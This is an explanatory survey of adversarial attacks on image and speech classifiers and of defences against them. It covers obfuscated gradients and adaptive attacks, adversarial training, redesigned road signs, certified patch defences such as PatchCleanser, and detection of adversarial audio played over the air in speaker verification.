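Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. Their developers had claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model still made errors on slightly altered images, but an attacker could no longer find those images by following its gradient. Adaptive attacks, all tested on image files, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

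Some of the seven used randomness to hide the gradient. One defence resized each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then added a random border to bring it to 331, which gave 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The developers attacked a small, fixed set of these versions, and Inception v3 still classified 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more versions as "computationally impossible".

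EOT can average over a new random sample of the versions at each step, so an attacker doesn't need to go through them all. With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, EOT reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to zero. It produced the attacker's chosen label for every picture, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model in all ten random draws. The developers' own attack had overfitted to its fixed set of versions, much as Ettenhofer's speech attacks later overfitted to a fixed pool of room echoes. Random resizing gives an attacker the same problem as a moving camera, and Athalye had already solved it for the cat picture.

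A second random defence switched off some of the network's units each time it ran. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, which is unreliable when the gradient changes from run to run. If brightening a pixel raises the model's error by 3 in 70% of runs and lowers it by 4 in the rest, the gradient from one run points the wrong way 30% of the time. The average over many runs is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9, which is the right direction. By averaging gradients over ten runs per step, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the model's accuracy to 9% with changes of about 4 levels and to zero with changes of 8.

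Other defences used operations that have no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression or rounding colours to fewer levels. Attackers can get past them by calculating the gradient as if the operation had left the picture unchanged, an approximation that Xu's team later applied to a printer and phone. One group had proposed five such clean-up operations for ImageNet pictures. The best kept accuracy above 60% in the group's own tests, but adaptive attacks reduced it to zero.

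Several symptoms suggest that an attack has failed because of a bad gradient and not because the model is robust:

- a single-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random guessing finds errors that the gradient misses;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.

Kurakin's photographs had shown the first of these symptoms. Printing the images and photographing them with a phone acted like a defence that the attack did not account for, as Xu's small test later suggested.

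### Training on the attack

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. In effect, this minimises the worst-case loss from the 2019 checklist.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the better of the two models kept 47% accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels. Adding another defence to adversarial training could lower accuracy under attack. One team added a new way of encoding pixel values and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but an adaptive attack cut that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone.

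Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the kinds of changes it was trained on. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that training only on max-norm perturbations, which cap how much each pixel can change, gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. A sticker is very different from a max-norm perturbation because it can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Developers can instead train on simulated stickers. Defense against Occlusion Attacks places a square on each training picture where it most increases the model's error, optimises the colours inside the square to increase the error further, and trains the model to classify the covered picture correctly.

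In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) built on this method with a less common defence, changing the road signs themselves. Signs follow published standards, so an authority could in principle choose symbols that are harder to attack. They kept the outer shape of seven signs, including "no trucks" and "slippery road", and tried five alternative symbols for each. They chose the symbols that made models most resistant to attack, then used gradients to adjust the symbols' colours while training the classifier.

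They ran the whole procedure separately for two threat models. A digital attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, and a physical attacker could add four coloured stickers covering about 5% of the image. Both attackers knew the classifier's parameters, and any error counted as a success. The classifiers for the standard signs had also been adversarially trained, against small changes in the digital case and occluding squares in the physical case.

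| Attacker | Signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Standard | 87.84% | 49.25% |
| Digital | Redesigned | 93.47% | 74.43% |
| Physical | Standard | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| Physical | Redesigned | 97.11% | 83.86% |

Redesigning the signs raised both clean accuracy and robustness, whereas many defences lose some clean accuracy to gain robustness. Most of the benefit came from the colours, but random colours, or colours chosen only to be far apart, did worse than changing the symbols alone.

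The choice of attack also affected the result. Shua and colleagues first tried Eykholt's black and white stickers in their published positions, but these were designed for stop signs and rarely fooled the classifier. They then built a stronger attack by searching for the most damaging position for each of the four stickers and allowing any colour. Testing only the published stickers would have made both sets of signs look much safer than they were.

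In an online test, 108 people correctly identified the standard signs 94% of the time, the signs designed to resist stickers 93% of the time, and those designed to resist digital changes 90% of the time. The participants had seen a legend beforehand, so the test doesn't show that drivers would understand an unfamiliar sign without one.

The largest practical obstacle is that each threat model led to a different set of signs, and a road can have only one set. The team knew of no defence that protected a model against both attackers. They also tested only in simulation, pasting symbols into photographs of Austrian motorway signs and adding blur, noise and changes of light. They argue that printed stickers would work less well than digital ones, which would make their figures a lower bound on real robustness. That bound holds only for the attacks they tried, and a camera could also make the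 clean signs harder to read.

### A guarantee against one patch

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one found later. A certified defence avoids this problem with a proof that no attack within its threat model can change the model's answer for a given image. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang et al. (2020) proposed the first certified defence against patches, after finding that simple white-box attacks broke earlier patch defences. Their method was practical only for small networks and small images.

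Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to protect any image classifier. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of square masks, spaced so that at least one of them completely covers a patch of that size wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and classify each result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
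2. Otherwise, find the most common label, and pick out every mask that gave a different one.
3. Leave one of those masks in place, add each mask in the set as a second mask, and classify again. If every label matches the one from the first mask alone, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this check, return the most common label.

Suppose there are four masks, and only mask D covers a patch on a stop sign. The classifier outputs "speed limit" under A and B, "yield" under C and "stop" under D, so the most common label is wrong. The defence checks C by adding each of the other masks in turn. Adding D hides the patch and changes the label to "stop", so "yield" fails the check. When the defence checks D, the patch stays hidden whichever mask it adds, so the label is always "stop", and the defence returns it.

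The guarantee applies to any picture that, before an attack, the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. For such a picture, no step can return a wrong label. The labels in step 1 can't all be wrong, because one mask hides the patch. A wrong minority label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The defence can't reach step 4 with a wrong majority, because the mask that hides the patch would already have passed step 3 with the right label. The proof holds whatever the patch's colours or position, and whatever the attacker knows.

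Xiang and colleagues could therefore measure robustness without running any attack, by calculating the share of clean test pictures that met the condition, known as certified accuracy. On ImageNet, they assumed one square patch covering 2% of the picture, or 32 by 32 pixels out of 224 by 224. With six mask positions in each direction, each mask has to be 64 by 64 pixels, so it hides about 8% of the picture, four times as much as the patch.

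A vision transformer with this defence classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without it. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence, which classified only 54.6% of clean pictures correctly. The main drawback was speed, as each picture took about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

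The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. Assuming a larger patch barely affects clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy, which was 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the picture. Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 pictures, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. A guarantee against one square therefore doesn't cover a group of separate stickers like those Eykholt's team put on stop signs.

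### Why certified defences struggle with road signs

The guarantee requires the classifier to recognise an object with parts of it hidden. This is a problem for speed limit signs, which can't be told apart when the number is covered, whereas a dog is usually recognisable without its ears. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested *PatchCleanser* on 2,000 German road sign images, assuming a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained classifiers, its certified accuracy was only 1.7% and 4.8%.

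The smaller classifier had an error rate of about 3% with a single mask near the edge of the picture, but between 50% and 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. The defence couldn't certify any of the 651 speed limit signs with this classifier, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask covers the digits.

Saxena and colleagues left the defence unchanged and retrained the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of its masks, favouring masks near the centre. These are the results for the larger classifier, a ResNet-50:

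| Training | Clean pictures, no defence | Clean pictures, with defence | Certified | Attacked pictures, no defence | Attacked pictures, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy under attack because the classifier misread so many masked signs. Training with masks fixed this and raised certified accuracy to 60.0%, but accuracy on clean pictures was 2.4 percentage points lower with the defence running.

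The attack that left accuracy at 85.7% optimised each patch against the classifier alone, at a random position, without accounting for the masks. An adaptive attack could push accuracy lower, but the certificate guarantees that no patch within the threat model could push it below 60.0% on these pictures. Worst-case accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence is therefore somewhere from 60.0% to 85.7%. For the normally trained model, the corresponding range is 4.8% to 74.6%.

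The team tested only digital patches and left printed stickers for future work. In principle, the guarantee also covers a printed sticker, whatever its colours, provided that it changes only pixels inside a square of the assumed size. But the photograph without the sticker must also pass the test with every pair of masks, and glare, blur or a steep angle could make that less likely.

Researchers have recently focused mostly on making certified defences faster or more widely usable. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the two rounds of masking with one, in which exactly k masks cover each possible patch position. If the labels for the masked pictures disagree, the defence looks for a label that appears exactly k times. With masks 64 pixels wide and the 32-pixel patch, covering every position twice would take 98 masked pictures, compared with up to 666 combinations of one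 or two masks in *PatchCleanser*. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than *PatchCleanser*'s on standard image collections. The counting rule gives a clear answer only if no wrong label also appears exactly k times, and the attacker can influence every masked picture in which the patch remains visible.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-round method to classifiers that list several objects in one picture. It describes *PatchCleanser* as the state of the art for classifiers that give a single label. *MRCert* (2026) treats the newer systems *PatchCURE* and *CrossCert*, both from 2024, as the strongest of their kinds.

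### Cleaning up or rejecting sound

Simple clean-up operations offer speech recognisers little protection from an attacker who knows about them. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on audio files, hidden phrases survived added noise and MP3 compression when the attack was designed to withstand them, although the perturbation became louder. The extra loudness could help a listener notice the attack, but it doesn't protect an unattended phone. *Hidden Voice Commands* did not test its defences against attacks designed to evade them.

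Researchers have run tests with real playback on speaker verification, in which a system accepts a voice if its similarity score against a stored sample is high enough. A bank might use this to identify callers. The attacker alters a recording of one person so that the system accepts it as another. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* built a collection of about 630,000 such recordings, totalling 800 hours. Most were played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a phone 30 centimetres away.

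Playback alone stopped many attacks on RawNet, one of the four systems tested, which learns its own features from raw sound. The attacks always worked when supplied as audio files but succeeded only 33.5% of the time after playback. The researchers then trained a network to imitate the loudspeaker and phone, and continued each attack until it worked in simulated playback, which raised the success rate to 66.9%. Attacks on ECAPA, which uses features designed by engineers, worked almost every time with or without this simulation.

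One way to detect such attacks is to rebuild a recording with a speech synthesiser and compare the speaker scores before and after. Rebuilding tends to remove the perturbation, so a large change in the score suggests an attack. The method works less well if the attacker targeted a different model from the one the defender uses to calculate the scores.

The researchers' alternative never looks at attacks during training. A network turns each genuine recording into a point, and training gathers these points inside a small sphere with centre c and radius R. The detector rejects a new recording if its distance from the centre,

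d(x) = ‖g(x) − c‖,

is greater than R, where g(x) is the recording's point. If R is 2 and a recording lands 2.5 from the centre, the detector flags it.

The basic version often flagged unfamiliar speech as an attack. After training on audiobooks, it flagged 8.0% of genuine audiobook recordings but 65.7% of genuine YouTube recordings, which have more background noise. The final version uses features from several layers of wav2vec 2.0 and is trained to represent the two kinds of genuine speech more similarly.

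| Detector | Genuine audiobooks flagged | Genuine YouTube speech flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the speech | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| Sphere, basic version | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| Sphere, final version | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

The final detector misses far fewer attacks than the older method, but it flagged 11.3% of genuine recordings overall. If 10 of 10,000 calls to a bank were attacks, the detector would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 1,130 genuine calls. A bank could ask flagged callers for a second form of identification, but it could hardly refuse them service.

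The detector may also have been partly recognising playback rather than the perturbations. The genuine recordings came directly from existing speech collections, while more than nine tenths of the attacks had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone. Recognising playback might still be useful to a bank, since an honest caller speaks live, but the result would then be weak evidence about detecting adversarial examples. Playing unaltered speech through the same equipment would separate the two effects.

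None of the attacks took the detector into account. An adaptive attacker who knew its parameters could add the distance from the sphere to the quantity being minimised:

speaker loss + λ·max(0, d(x + δ) − R)

The second term is zero when the recording falls inside the sphere, so the optimiser would search for a perturbation that fools both the speaker model and the detector. EOT or the researchers' own loudspeaker simulation could then make the perturbation robust to playback. Until someone tests this attack, the 11.2% miss rate applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.
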